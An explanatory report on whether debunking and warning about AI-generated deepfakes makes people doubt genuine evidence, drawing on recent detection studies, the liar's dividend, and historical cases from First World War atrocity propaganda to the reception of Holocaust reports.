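# Does exposing AI-generated fakes make people doubt true evidence?

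## What is being asked, and how doubt is measured

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is synthetic media that misrepresents a real person or event and is realistic enough to pass for a recording. Much of the concern about deepfakes is that people will believe them. Another concern is that people who know such fakes exist will stop believing true recordings and reports.

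That concern has a precedent. In the years after the First World War, writers and politicians showed that many Allied stories of German atrocities were false, and in the 1940s many people dismissed accurate reports of the Holocaust as more invented atrocity stories. The question now is whether AI-generated fakes, along with warnings about them and debunks (public demonstrations that a particular story or recording is false), will similarly lead people to reject genuine evidence.

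### Where doubt comes from and what it changes

Suppose a genuine video shows a mayor taking a bribe, and a resident who watches it does not believe it. The resident may have seen so many fakes, whether or not anyone pointed them out, that they now distrust all video. A debunk of an earlier, unrelated video may have made them doubt this one too. This would be spillover, the effect of a debunk or warning on belief in items it was not about. The resident may have heard a general warning, which tells people that fakes are common without identifying which items are fake. Or the mayor may have claimed on television that the video was AI-generated.

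In ordinary life, these four causes tend to occur together. A news report that debunks a fake usually shows the fake, often adds that such fakes are spreading, and may quote a politician who says that some other recording is fake too. Separating the causes still matters because they call for different responses. If debunks cause the doubt, fact-checkers have to weigh each correction against its side effects, but if denials cause it, they can keep debunking as before, and the remedy is to check denials quickly and publicly.

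The effects can also occur separately. The resident may disbelieve only this video, become worse at telling true items from false ones in general, or trust the news media less. Most surveys measure this last effect, but lower trust is hard to interpret without knowing how much trust the media in question deserve. A person may also believe the video but not act on it, or half believe it and decide that isn't enough to base a vote on.

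Willingness to act is the hardest of these to study, so researchers often ask whether people would share an item instead. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, had 973 American adults judge whether silent clips of everyday scenes were AI-generated or human-made, and say how likely they would be to send each one to family or friends. Excessive certainty went with more willingness to share clips that viewers took to be human-made, and with less willingness to share those they took to be AI-generated. Participants gave both answers about the same clip one after the other, so this is only a correlation, and forwarding a clip of an everyday scene is very different from testifying against a mayor. Still, the result suggests that people's judgement about where a clip came from can affect what they do with it.

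### The liar's dividend

The best-known account of how deepfakes could undermine true evidence is *Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018). They observed that some of the most dangerous lies are denials, and described two ways deepfakes can help a guilty person deny the truth. The person can forge a recording that appears to contradict the accusation, which Chesney and Citron considered risky because someone may expose the forgery. Or the person can claim that the genuine recording is a deepfake. They used the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by calling true, damaging evidence fake when people know that fakes exist.

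*Deep Fakes* predicts that the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. A mayor who blamed a deepfake in 1990 would have persuaded nobody, because nobody had heard of one. On this account, the excuse has become more plausible as the public has learned about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron also expected people to doubt selectively, because knowing that fakes exist gives them a convenient reason to reject whatever they already disliked. They based these predictions on reasoning and had no measurements of the effect.

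The idea remains influential. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily considers the dismissal of real material a bigger worry than people falling for something AI-generated. The liar's dividend is narrower than public doubt, however. It is what a liar gains by calling real evidence fake, compared with keeping quiet, apologising or offering some other excuse. The public could become very doubtful of video without any particular politician benefiting.

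### Scepticism and cynicism

Some doubt is healthy. In this report, a sceptic withholds belief until there is good evidence, whereas a cynic keeps doubting however good the evidence is. Both may doubt a single anonymous clip of a mayor, but only the sceptic will believe it once a second camera angle, the original file or a bank record supports it. A study that only records whether people doubt one clip therefore cannot distinguish scepticism from cynicism. To do that, researchers would have to vary the strength of the evidence.

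Two remarks from the 2026 American election season show how similar scepticism and cynicism can sound. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. This is a demanding scepticism, since proof would still persuade them. In an interview for *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, described a worse attitude, the cynicism of voters who no longer know what to believe and so decide to believe nothing. Both were giving informed opinions about where things might lead, not reporting measurements.

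### Discernment and response bias

To tell whether a warning has helped or harmed, researchers need to show people both true and false items. Suppose a group watches 100 true clips and 100 false clips, and accepts 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. Discernment is the rate at which people accept true items minus the rate at which they accept false ones, which here is 30 percentage points. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject items, whether they are true or false.

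| | True clips accepted (of 100) | False clips accepted (of 100) | Discernment | All clips accepted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Warning A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Warning B | 70 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

Warning A has made the group more suspicious of clips in general. People fall for ten fewer fakes but reject ten more genuine clips, so they are no better than before at telling which is which. With Warning B, they fall for twenty fewer fakes and reject no more genuine clips. An experiment that showed only fakes would have made both warnings look successful. Counting only the total number of clips people accepted would have made the warnings look identical, because both reduce it from 110 to 90.

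Many studies express the same two quantities in the terms of signal detection theory, a statistical method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of true clips that people accept and F the share of false clips that they accept, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 0.5 is 0, z of 0.7 is about 0.52). Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

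Sensitivity (d′) measures discernment, and the criterion (c) measures response bias. On this coding, a positive c means a lean towards rejecting. The unwarned group has a d′ of 0.78 and a c of −0.14. Warning A leaves d′ at 0.78 but raises c to +0.14, while Warning B raises d′ to 1.37 and c to +0.16. So a shift towards rejection does not by itself show that people have become less likely to believe true evidence.

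Discernment can also rise while people accept fewer true items. If a third warning left the group accepting 62 true clips and 12 false ones, the gap would be 50 points, the same as for Warning B, but the group would be accepting eight fewer true clips than without a warning. The number of true items people accept, shown in the first column, is therefore the better measure of whether they have come to doubt true evidence. Studies that report only a discernment score leave this number out.

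The even split between true and false clips also makes Warning A look better than it would if fakes were rare. Suppose a person sees 1,000 clips, of which 950 are genuine. At the unwarned rates, this person accepts 665 genuine clips and 20 fakes. After Warning A, the person accepts 570 genuine clips and 15 fakes, losing 95 true beliefs to avoid 5 false ones. If 500 of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same warning would remove 50 true beliefs and prevent 50 false ones. The harm from blanket suspicion therefore depends on how common fakes are.

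### How realistic and how common synthetic media are in late 2026

Viewers can still tell real video from AI-generated video better than chance, though not by much. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested an estimated 118 student volunteers on muted five-second clips of one person speaking, some genuine and some from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The students correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the genuine clips. In the same sessions, they identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other recent collections, which consist largely of altered or animated faces.

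Detection rates varied widely around the average. The students identified 76.5% of the clips from the generator Grok Imagine 1.0 as fake, but only 25.2% of those that the generator LTX 2.3 had built from the opening frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so their discernment for that set of LTX clips was about one point, or effectively zero. Automated detectors were also unreliable. The best of nine, all trained on older material, scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

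Other studies found similar results with different subjects. In the November 2025 experiment by Xue and colleagues, participants judged 62.5% of clips correctly overall, with a mean d′ of 0.66 and no average bias toward either answer. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, in *Synthetic Realities* (2025), found 60% accuracy among 87 viewers, who often mistook footage of natural environments for AI-generated video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers watched real and generated crisis footage and identified 60.3% of the generated clips, but only 40.7% of those from the generator Seedance 2.0.

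Mistakes about genuine clips are more relevant to whether people doubt true evidence. The crisis reviewers called 22.8% of the real footage generated, Shykula and colleagues' students called 24.0% of it fake, and in the study by Xue and colleagues the share was about 37%. Nobody had debunked anything for these viewers or told them that a particular clip was suspect. But asking someone to sort clips into real and fake is itself a kind of warning, and it invites the assumption that there are plenty of both. The students did not know that half of their 30 clips were fake, yet the number they called real clustered around 15. We therefore can't conclude from these rates that people reject a quarter of the real video they see in daily life.

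It is much less certain how many fakes people encounter outside the laboratory. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, published in October 2026, but this is one expert's estimate rather than a count.

Political advertising is easier to track because spending on it is recorded. Rogelberg reports that by 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, backed by more than $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, relays a figure of $187 million for the November midterms from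 the journalism institute Poynter.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls these totals an undercount. The project's researchers find AI-made advertisements through disclaimers, press reports and their own viewing, but federal law does not require a disclaimer and a well-made clip may escape notice. As a measure of deepfakes, however, the totals are far too high, because some of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. By contrast, an advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a fabricated monologue. The spending does show that by late 2026 American voters could encounter synthetic video in the ordinary course of a campaign, mostly without a label.

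### What each kind of evidence can contribute

The historical case has real stakes and decades of hindsight, but it happened only once, and nobody can rerun the 1940s without the debunked stories of the First World War. A probability model can show when a reasonable person should believe evidence less, though people may not behave that way. Only experiments can isolate a single cause of doubt, but they usually last a few minutes and participants have little at stake. Documented incidents prove that people do call real recordings fake, but seldom show whether the claim persuaded anyone. Surveys and field data cover whole populations over years, but every cause of doubt is operating at once.

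## The historical case: Great War atrocity stories and their debunking

### The killings of 1914

The false atrocity stories of the First World War grew up around real atrocities. The German army invaded Belgium on 4 August 1914 and crossed into France later that month. Its soldiers shot civilians in large groups, used others as human shields and burned down houses. They killed 674 people in the Belgian town of Dinant, most of them on 23 August, and burned the university library in Leuven. In the fullest study, *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer counted about 6,500 civilian deaths in the two countries, most of them in Belgium. The encyclopedia article *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (1914-1918-online, 2014) summarises their findings as more than 5,000 dead and 129 towns wholly or partly destroyed between August and October.

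Horne and Kramer also explained the killings. German soldiers expected civilians to fire on them, as French irregulars had done in the war of 1870–71. When they heard shots, often from their own nervous comrades, they blamed the villagers and took revenge. Belgium's Civic Guard wore such rudimentary uniforms that the Germans mistook its members for guerrillas. Some people attacked German soldiers, but Horne and Kramer found no organised civilian resistance.

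According to 1914-1918-online, their critics object that they relied heavily on wartime documents, some connected with propaganda, and that many civilians died in the fighting and not necessarily through war crimes. The exact total is therefore open to argument, but the army did kill civilians on a large scale.

### The Bryce Report

In December 1914 the British government asked James Bryce, a respected scholar and former ambassador to Washington, to chair a committee on the alleged German atrocities. Its report came out in May 1915, a few days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*. The evidence consisted of some 1,200 witness statements, mostly from Belgian refugees, and extracts from German soldiers' diaries. The lawyers who took the statements did not put the witnesses under oath. The committee members interviewed no witnesses themselves and published the statements without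 names.

The committee was right on the central point, that German troops had killed civilians in large numbers. But it also gave credence to stories of sadistic cruelty that nobody could verify, such as soldiers spearing babies on bayonets or cutting off children's hands. 1914-1918-online criticises the report for affirming even the most brutal rumours while appearing to analyse them scientifically. Francesco Nitti, who became Italy's prime minister in 1919, later wrote that he and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had investigated stories of mutilated children and that every case they looked into proved to be a myth.

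The same officially backed report had therefore given the public both the true charge and the doubtful ones. Readers who later learned that the mutilated children were a myth had good reason to wonder what else was false, and the report named no witnesses who could answer them.

### The corpse factory

The most notorious false story was that the German army boiled down its own dead soldiers for their fat. Neander (2013), in *The German Corpse Factory*, traces it to several separate rumours. The German army had introduced a system for processing animal carcasses in occupied territory, and local people were suspicious of it because it was new to them. Belgians also told one another that the Germans were burning their own dead soldiers in disgraceful conditions. People in Britain and France knew that the naval blockade had left Germany short of fats, and some speculated that the Germans were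 using soldiers' bodies to make margarine, or glycerine for munitions.

Neander writes that around the start of March 1917, British propagandists turned these rumours into a story and spread it in China and Australasia. Later that month the Belgian exile press described a factory in Germany, near the Belgian border, that made industrial oils and fats from soldiers killed on the Western Front.

A German newspaper then unintentionally seemed to confirm the Belgian account of the factory. On 10 April 1917 the Berlin *Lokal-Anzeiger* printed a dispatch in which its war correspondent, Karl Rosner, mentioned a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt*, a plant for processing *Kadaver*. The word normally means an animal carcass, while a dead soldier would be a *Leiche* or *Leichnam*. On 17 April *The Times* and the *Daily Mail*, both part of Lord Northcliffe's newspaper group, published Rosner's remark alongside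 the Belgian account, with *Kadaver* translated as "corpse". The *Daily Mail* alone sold more than a million copies a day. Reuters sent the story abroad at once, and within weeks newspapers all over the world had printed it.

Germany denied the story. On 30 April a member of parliament asked the government about it, and Lord Robert Cecil, a minister at the Foreign Office, replied that he had no information beyond what the press had published. He added that, given Germany's other actions, he did not find the charge incredible. People's knowledge of what had happened in 1914 was now making a false story easier to believe.

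The story collapsed in the autumn of 1925. In October, American newspapers reported a speech in New York by John Charteris, a retired brigadier-general who had been head of intelligence at British army headquarters in France. According to these reports, Charteris said he had invented the story using photographs found on dead German soldiers. He said he had taken the caption from a picture of horse carcasses on their way to a processing plant and put it on a picture of dead soldiers on their way to burial. Back in Britain, he denied having said this.

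Members of parliament wanted an explanation, and on 2 December 1925 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the German Chancellor had authorised him to say the story had never had any foundation. Chamberlain said that the British government accepted this denial and that he hoped nobody would revive the false report. He did not say who had started it, although Neander describes the government as having formally apologised and admitted that Allied propagandists had invented the story. Chamberlain also had diplomatic reasons for wanting the matter closed. The German Chancellor and foreign minister were in London, where the day before they had signed the Locarno treaties, which aimed to reconcile Germany with its former enemies.

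Charteris's reported boast suggested that British officers had lied on purpose, which gave people a reason to distrust other things the government had told them about the enemy. An ordinary correction would have shown only that some newspapers had made a mistake.

### Hoax or rumour?

Historians still disagree about whether anyone lied. Neander calls the story the "master hoax" of British wartime propaganda and argues that someone deliberately mistranslated Rosner's report and took it out of context. In a 2010 study, he and Randal Marlin, a Canadian scholar of propaganda, compared the campaign with later ones, including those that accompanied the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, and found that they were built in similar ways.

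Adrian Gregory, a historian of wartime Britain, argued in *The Last Great War* (2008) that atrocity stories generally began as popular rumours that newspapers then picked up, and that it was a mistake to see most of them as a technique propagandists used on a gullible public. He thought the public misled the newspapers more often than the newspapers misled the public. In *The German Corpse Factory*, a summary of a talk to a historical society, Badsey (2020) treats whether the British government created the corpse factory story as a question to investigate. He notes that Germany denounced the story as lying British government propaganda both during and after the war.

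The two positions are closer than they look. Neander documents rumours in several countries before April 1917, so it is unlikely that Charteris or any other single person invented the story. He grants that Gregory has a point and describes a feedback loop in which newspapers printed rumours, readers repeated them with more confidence because they had seen them in print, and editors then published the readers' letters. But editors could choose whether to keep the loop going. The general manager of Reuters also held an unpaid senior post in the British propaganda service, so press and government were not fully separate.

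The main disagreement is over whether the mistranslation was deliberate. It could have been an innocent mistake, because the English "cadaver" and the French *cadavre* both usually refer to a human body. But *The Times* had people who could read German, and the mistake fit a story already going round. Neither point settles what the translator intended.

The story's true origin may matter less for later belief than the origin people heard about. The public learned in 1925 that the story was false, and took this as evidence of how skilfully governments lie. If Gregory is right, it instead showed how easily rumours spread in wartime.

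### How separate debunks became a general rule

Two writers then drew a general theory of atrocity stories from the exposure of particular ones. In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described them as a standard tool for making a population hate its enemy, and advised, as a rule of thumb, that a propagandist who has failed to enrage people should try an atrocity story. Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour member of parliament who had opposed the war from the start, catalogued wartime lies, mostly Allied ones, in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928), with a chapter each on the corpse factory and the Belgian baby without hands. According to Neander, scholars generally accepted Lasswell and Ponsonby's picture of atrocity propaganda until historians began to re-examine it around the turn of this century.

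Chamberlain had told readers that one report was untrue. In their books, Lasswell and Ponsonby turned a set of debunks into a general warning, in the terms used earlier, by telling readers that governments at war routinely produce such reports. This gave readers a reason to doubt the next report before knowing anything about it.

Horne and Kramer found that in the 1920s and 1930s many people in the Allied countries came to regard even the real killings of 1914 as an invention. The Bryce Report had presented the killings at Dinant alongside stories of mutilated children, and people who rejected the stories tended to reject Dinant too. The historian Nicoletta Gullace, in *Allied Propaganda and World War I* (2011), links this change of opinion to the political dispute over who was to blame for the war, and argues that later media scholars inherited the sceptical view without noticing its origin.

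The German government had much to gain from the debunking of atrocity stories. The Treaty of Versailles held Germany responsible for the damage of the war and required it to hand over men accused of war crimes. Throughout the 1920s, a section of the German foreign ministry worked to refute the charge of war guilt, paying for a research centre and a journal and supporting sympathetic writers abroad. In 1927, a committee of the German parliament declared that Belgian civilians had waged an illegal guerrilla war, repeating the army's excuse from 1914.

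In Germany, the exposure of false reports also helped the "stab in the back" myth that enemies within the country had betrayed an undefeated army, as 1914-1918-online notes. If Allied propaganda had been all lies, it was easier to believe that lies and treachery had beaten Germany.

This resembles the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron described, but on the scale of a state. Germany had always denied both the true and the false charges. Its denials became more persuasive after 1925 because its denial of the most famous charge had turned out to be true.

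Some historians go further and blame the debunkers. Jeff Lipkes, who wrote a history of the killings in Belgium, accuses the interwar writers on propaganda of using absurd stories as "red herrings" to draw attention away from real German crimes. Lipkes thinks a false story is good evidence of wartime dishonesty only if a reputable newspaper or an official statement carried it. Neander replies that Lipkes breaks his own standard by dismissing even an author whose false stories had received ample press coverage. The corpse factory story meets this standard, since *The Times* printed it.

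Historians can't easily tell how many people came to disbelieve in the events of 1914, because regular opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s. They have to judge from books, newspapers and speeches, which overrepresent people with strong opinions. Debunks were also not the only influence on what people believed. By the late 1920s many people in Britain and America had concluded that the war was a waste of life, which gave them a motive for believing that governments had tricked them into it.

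### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

Clyde Miller's regret about the war led to an attempt to teach Americans to recognise propaganda. In 1918, as a newspaper reporter in Cleveland, Miller heard the socialist leader Eugene Debs speak against the war. *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022) describes how Miller reported Debs to the federal prosecutor, pressed for a trial and appeared as a leading witness. Debs received a ten-year sentence. Miller then spent six months in France. Decades later, he wrote that he had learned there how propaganda worked and had decided that Debs was right.

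By 1937 Miller was teaching at Columbia University's Teachers College. He founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with a $10,000 grant from Edward Filene, a Boston department-store owner, and its monthly bulletin began in October. In its first collected volume, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) named three ways of dealing with propaganda and chose to analyse it and "see how much truth there is in it", rather than suppress it or answer it with counter-propaganda.

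The Institute became famous for a list of seven devices. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, shows that Miller devised the list himself for his teaching:

- Name calling gives a person or idea an ugly label, such as "heretic" or "communist".
- Glittering generalities are vague words of praise, such as "freedom" or "honour".
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something people revere, such as a flag or a church.
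- A testimonial links an idea to a person or institution that the audience favours.
- With the plain-folks device, a leader poses as an ordinary person.
- Card stacking selects, distorts or invents facts.
- The bandwagon appeal is that everybody else has already joined.

Teachers quickly adopted the list. More than 400 high schools, colleges and universities joined a trial study programme in the first year. Sproule cites an estimate that, within a few years, a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach, an early form of what schools now call media literacy.

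The method could make a student very good at spotting propaganda without making them any better at telling true reports from false ones. The Institute defined propaganda as any expression of opinion or any action designed to influence others towards a chosen end. By that definition, an accurate report of a massacre is propaganda if the sender wants help for the victims. Six of the seven devices concern the style of an appeal, and only card stacking concerns whether the facts are right.

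The Institute told students to find the facts before coming to a conclusion, but many of the questions it gave them for doing so were about the propagandist's purposes and interests. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a pamphlet for discussion groups of American soldiers, similarly advised readers to ask where a message came from, what its purpose was and whom it would benefit. Survivors of an atrocity look suspect when judged by such questions, even if everything they say is true, because they obviously want something.

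### The charge of cynicism

The first complaints came from teachers. Hobbs and McGee's *Teaching about Propaganda* quotes the educator Cummings, who wrote in 1939 that teachers who had tried propaganda analysis most often objected that their students became "cynical and 'smarty'". In 1941 another critic, Bruce Smith, described cynicism in the sense used earlier when he asked whether the method simply encouraged "a feeling that you can't trust any newspaper, any radio commentator, any political speaker".

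According to Sproule, the columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute of turning Americans into "amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every attempt to warn them about the Nazis. Lerner thought the resulting "universal skepticism" left the country unable to decide and so helped Hitler. The writer Lewis Mumford made similar criticisms.

Lerner and Mumford wanted America to oppose Hitler, and the Institute was examining British propaganda as well as German. Some of what they called scepticism may have been disagreement about going to war. The teachers' complaint is also an impression, but it deserves more weight because they saw their pupils every day and many had chosen to use the material. Hobbs and McGee conclude that treating propaganda as a set of tricks seemed to make students considerably more cynical, but they support this with educators' remarks rather than measurements.

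In *Glittering Generalities*, Bauer (2024) uses the Institute's letters and papers to make a different criticism. He argues that its leaders equated democracy with their own progressive politics, and so treated people who disagreed with them as victims of propaganda. In his view, the Institute worsened the problem it was fighting by teaching that an opponent's opinion was a kind of deception. The letters are good evidence of what Miller and his colleagues assumed, but they do not show what a pupil in Missouri learned from the bulletins.

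Miller had seen the danger early, writing to a board member in January 1938 that the Institute should not give the impression that "we are simply de-bunkers". The Institute added exercises in which students traced where their own opinions had come from, and it insisted that people who recognised propaganda still had to judge whether its aim was good or bad.

Miller responded to the charge of cynicism in 1941. He wrote that perhaps as many as two students in fifty might go through a temporary spell of "defeatism, fatalism or cynicism", but that the lessons strengthened the great majority's belief in democracy. He was defending his own programme, and the figure seems to have been a guess. If it was right, and a million children really did use the method, as many as 40,000 of them went through such a spell.

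The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war. It explained in its farewell bulletin that opponents of the war effort might misuse impartial analysis. Miller protested that analysis was needed more than ever in wartime and that the real problem was a lack of money.

### What anyone measured

Researchers tested whether these lessons helped students resist propaganda, but not whether they made students cynical. In 1939 Wayland Osborn published an experiment in teaching such resistance. *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016), a blog post on the history of these lessons, quotes his conclusion that a person may score highly on knowledge and intelligence and "yet be highly susceptible to propaganda influences". By 1942 the National Council for the Social Studies, an organisation of American teachers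 that had promoted lessons on propaganda five years earlier, considered the approach too narrow, partly because it had not made students less susceptible. Sproule cites other experiments from the 1940s which found that knowing the seven devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing people's attitudes.

These results count against the strongest version of the charge. If the students had stopped believing anything, they should have been hard to persuade, but propaganda still persuaded many of them. A milder version could still be true, because people can say that everything is propaganda and still be swayed by a message they like. Testing that version would have required giving trained and untrained students both accurate and false reports and comparing how many of each they believed. Nobody appears to have done this with the Institute's pupils.

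Hugh Elsbree, a professor of political science at Dartmouth College, discussed other explanations for students' cynicism in December 1940, when newspaper columnists and college presidents were blaming "debunking" professors for young people's indifference to democracy. In *American Student Morale*, Elsbree (1940) accepted that some students thought everything was propaganda and nothing was worth fighting for, but believed they were fewer than outsiders supposed and that their number was falling. He doubted that teaching had caused their cynicism, since attitude tests and experience both showed that professors did little to change students' basic opinions.

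Elsbree pointed instead to ten years of economic depression, the war in Europe, and well-off parents who had spent seven years telling their sons that President Roosevelt was a dictator. Those parents, he wrote, had cried "wolf" too many times. He was defending his own profession and gave no figures. But he also predicted that if teachers stopped examining American institutions and only praised them, students would notice and become more cynical than ever, a risk the critics of debunking had not considered.

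## The historical case: how reports of the Holocaust were received

### What reached London and Washington

In May 1942 London received a report from the Bund, a Jewish socialist party working underground in Warsaw, that the Germans had killed 700,000 Jews in occupied Poland. The *Daily Telegraph* printed the figure on 25 June, the historian Michael Fleming writes in The JC, and on 9 July the minister of information, Brendan Bracken, repeated the news at a press conference. That month the Polish government-in-exile in London also published reports of death camps at Chełmno, Bełżec and Sobibór.

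Evidence that the Germans meant to kill every Jew within their reach arrived in the second half of 1942. Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress representative in Geneva, reported this in a telegram that the US State Department eventually accepted as true. In November Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, reached London and described the killing of Warsaw's Jews. On 17 December the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, read the House of Commons an Allied declaration that Germany was carrying out Hitler's intention to exterminate the Jewish people in Europe.

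People took much longer to accept the news of Auschwitz. Fleming counts 45 reports of German actions against Jews there that reached the West between November 1942 and mid-June 1944. A British student later found a Foreign Office document which, according to the news agency JTA, proves that Britain and the United States knew about the camp's gas chambers as early as December 1942. But the report that changed opinion came from Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, two Slovak Jews who escaped in April 1944 and described how the SS selected a few new arrivals for work and gassed the rest.

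British and American diplomats in Switzerland cabled the main points home in late June. *The Van Pelt Report*, Robert Jan van Pelt's expert opinion for a London libel trial about Holocaust denial, traces the coverage in the *New York Times*. On 20 June the paper ran 22 lines on the killing of 7,000 Czech Jews at the camp. On 6 July its Geneva correspondent wrote in a long article that the facts had received "incontrovertible confirmation". On 23 July Soviet troops captured the camp at Majdanek, near Lublin, with several of its gas chambers intact.

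Most of these reports were right about the killing but got some details wrong, so anyone who wanted to doubt them could find a reason. A Polish account of Bełżec from July 1942 described an electrified plate that killed people standing on it. As van Pelt points out, no victim had yet left Bełżec alive, so the writer had to rely on rumour. Another Polish report said that an "air hammer" fell from the ceiling at Auschwitz. Vrba and Wetzler estimated that at least 1.5 million Jews were murdered there in two years, while van Pelt's figure for the camp's whole existence is about a million.

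### Officials and editors who remembered the last war

On 2 September 1942 the Polish embassy in Washington received a cable from Recha Sternbuch, who represented an Orthodox Jewish rescue organisation in Switzerland. She wrote that the Germans had murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto and were making soap and artificial fertiliser from the bodies. The murders were real, but the claim about soap closely resembled the corpse factory story, which the British government had disowned in 1925.

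Neander quotes several people who noticed the resemblance. Paul Squire, the American consul in Geneva, complained in a memorandum forwarded to Washington on 28 September 1942 that the reports from Poland included stories "obviously left over from the horror tales of the last war". Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote on 27 August 1943 that the reports reminded him of the old tale about making fat from corpses, "which was a grotesque lie". In September 1944, after reporters had visited Majdanek, the American Protestant magazine *The Christian Century* still found the parallel with the corpse factory "too striking to be overlooked".

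These documents are the best evidence that the earlier debunking affected how people received the later reports, because their writers were judging particular reports at the time and named the old stories as a reason for caution. Squire objected to stories that really were false, and his remark does not show that he disbelieved the killings. Cavendish-Bentinck was more skeptical. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Great Britain & the Holocaust*, he thought Poles and Jews were exaggerating German atrocities to stiffen British resolve, even though he had access to decrypted German police reports that mentioned the killing of Jews.

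Several journalists complained that the public was reacting in the same way. Deborah Lipstadt, a historian of the American press, collected their remarks in *Beyond Belief* (1986), and an excerpt is in *Holocaust (1 of 5)*, a file of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. In September 1942 Vernon McKenzie, writing in *Journalism Quarterly*, blamed an "attitude of cynicism" among Americans who had believed false stories in the First World War and were determined not to be "such simpletons" again. William Shirer, who had reported from Berlin, wrote in the *Washington Post* in March 1943 of a "silly sort of supercynicism and superskepticism". Near the end of the Second World War another reporter, Henry J. Taylor, remarked that people had believed the atrocity stories of the previous war, though few were true, and now disbelieved true ones.

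McKenzie and Shirer were explaining other people's doubts, so their remarks are weaker evidence than Cavendish-Bentinck's minute about his own doubts. Shirer also recalled that American visitors to Germany in the early Nazi years had told correspondents that the Nazis couldn't really be as bad as they reported. Those visitors had just seen orderly streets, which could explain their disbelief without the corpse factory story.

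A few influential people could also keep a report quiet, even when they believed it, because they thought others would not. Janda (2013), in *A Comparative and Analytical Study of News Reportage of the Holocaust*, cites the historian Peter Novick's finding that officials at both the American and the British wartime information agencies came to regard the facts as apparently confirmed. They still hesitated to publicise them, because they expected the public to think them exaggerated and to trust the agencies less. The World Jewish Congress handled Riegner's telegram cautiously because it feared that editors would see it as Jewish propaganda.

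### What the polls measured

In January 1943, a few weeks after the Allied declaration, the pollster Gallup asked Americans about the news that two million Jews had been killed in Europe. Lipstadt reports that nearly 30 per cent dismissed it as just a rumour and another 24 per cent had no opinion, which leaves slightly less than half who accepted it. Having no opinion is different from disbelief, and some of these people may not have heard the news.

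By November 1944 a large majority of Americans believed that the Germans were committing mass murder. The pollster George Gallup (1944) published this result in newspapers on 3 December in *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans are true*, which had a second headline that described the public's guess at the number of victims as too small. According to *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* (Greene and Newport, 2018), just under a quarter of those who answered thought that the Germans had murdered more than a million people in concentration camps, and 36 per cent thought the number was 100,000 or fewer.

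Greene and Newport compare these guesses with the more than five million Jews whom the Germans and their collaborators had killed by then. The comparison is slightly unfair to the respondents, because the poll asked about concentration camps and the Germans had shot many of their victims elsewhere. But van Pelt's figures for Auschwitz and Treblinka alone add up to almost two million deaths, so most of the guesses were still far too low.

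The two polls are hard to compare because Gallup asked about the killing of two million Jews in 1943 and about mass murder by Germans in 1944, and the capture of Majdanek came between them. Still, the polls show that about half the public accepted the central claim early in 1943, and that by late 1944 far more people had trouble accepting the number of dead than accepting that the murders had happened.

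The writer Arthur Koestler gave a much bleaker picture in an essay for the *New York Times Magazine* of 9 January 1944, which he later titled *On Disbelieving Atrocities*. Koestler (1944) wrote that nine out of ten average Americans dismissed reports of Nazi atrocities as propaganda and lies. Lipstadt repeats this as a finding from opinion polls. But the full text, which The Portal Wiki transcribed from a reading, shows that Koestler heard it from an American journalist he had recently met, who was describing "some recent public opinion survey". Koestler named neither the journalist nor the survey.

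The figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's results. If both were right, belief would have fallen from nearly half the public to a tenth within a year, then risen to three-quarters in the next ten months. The question Koestler described was also easier to say yes to than Gallup's, because it asked only whether the Nazis committed atrocities at all. The journalist may have misremembered the survey, or Koestler may have misremembered the conversation, but in either case the figure should not be used as a measure of American opinion.

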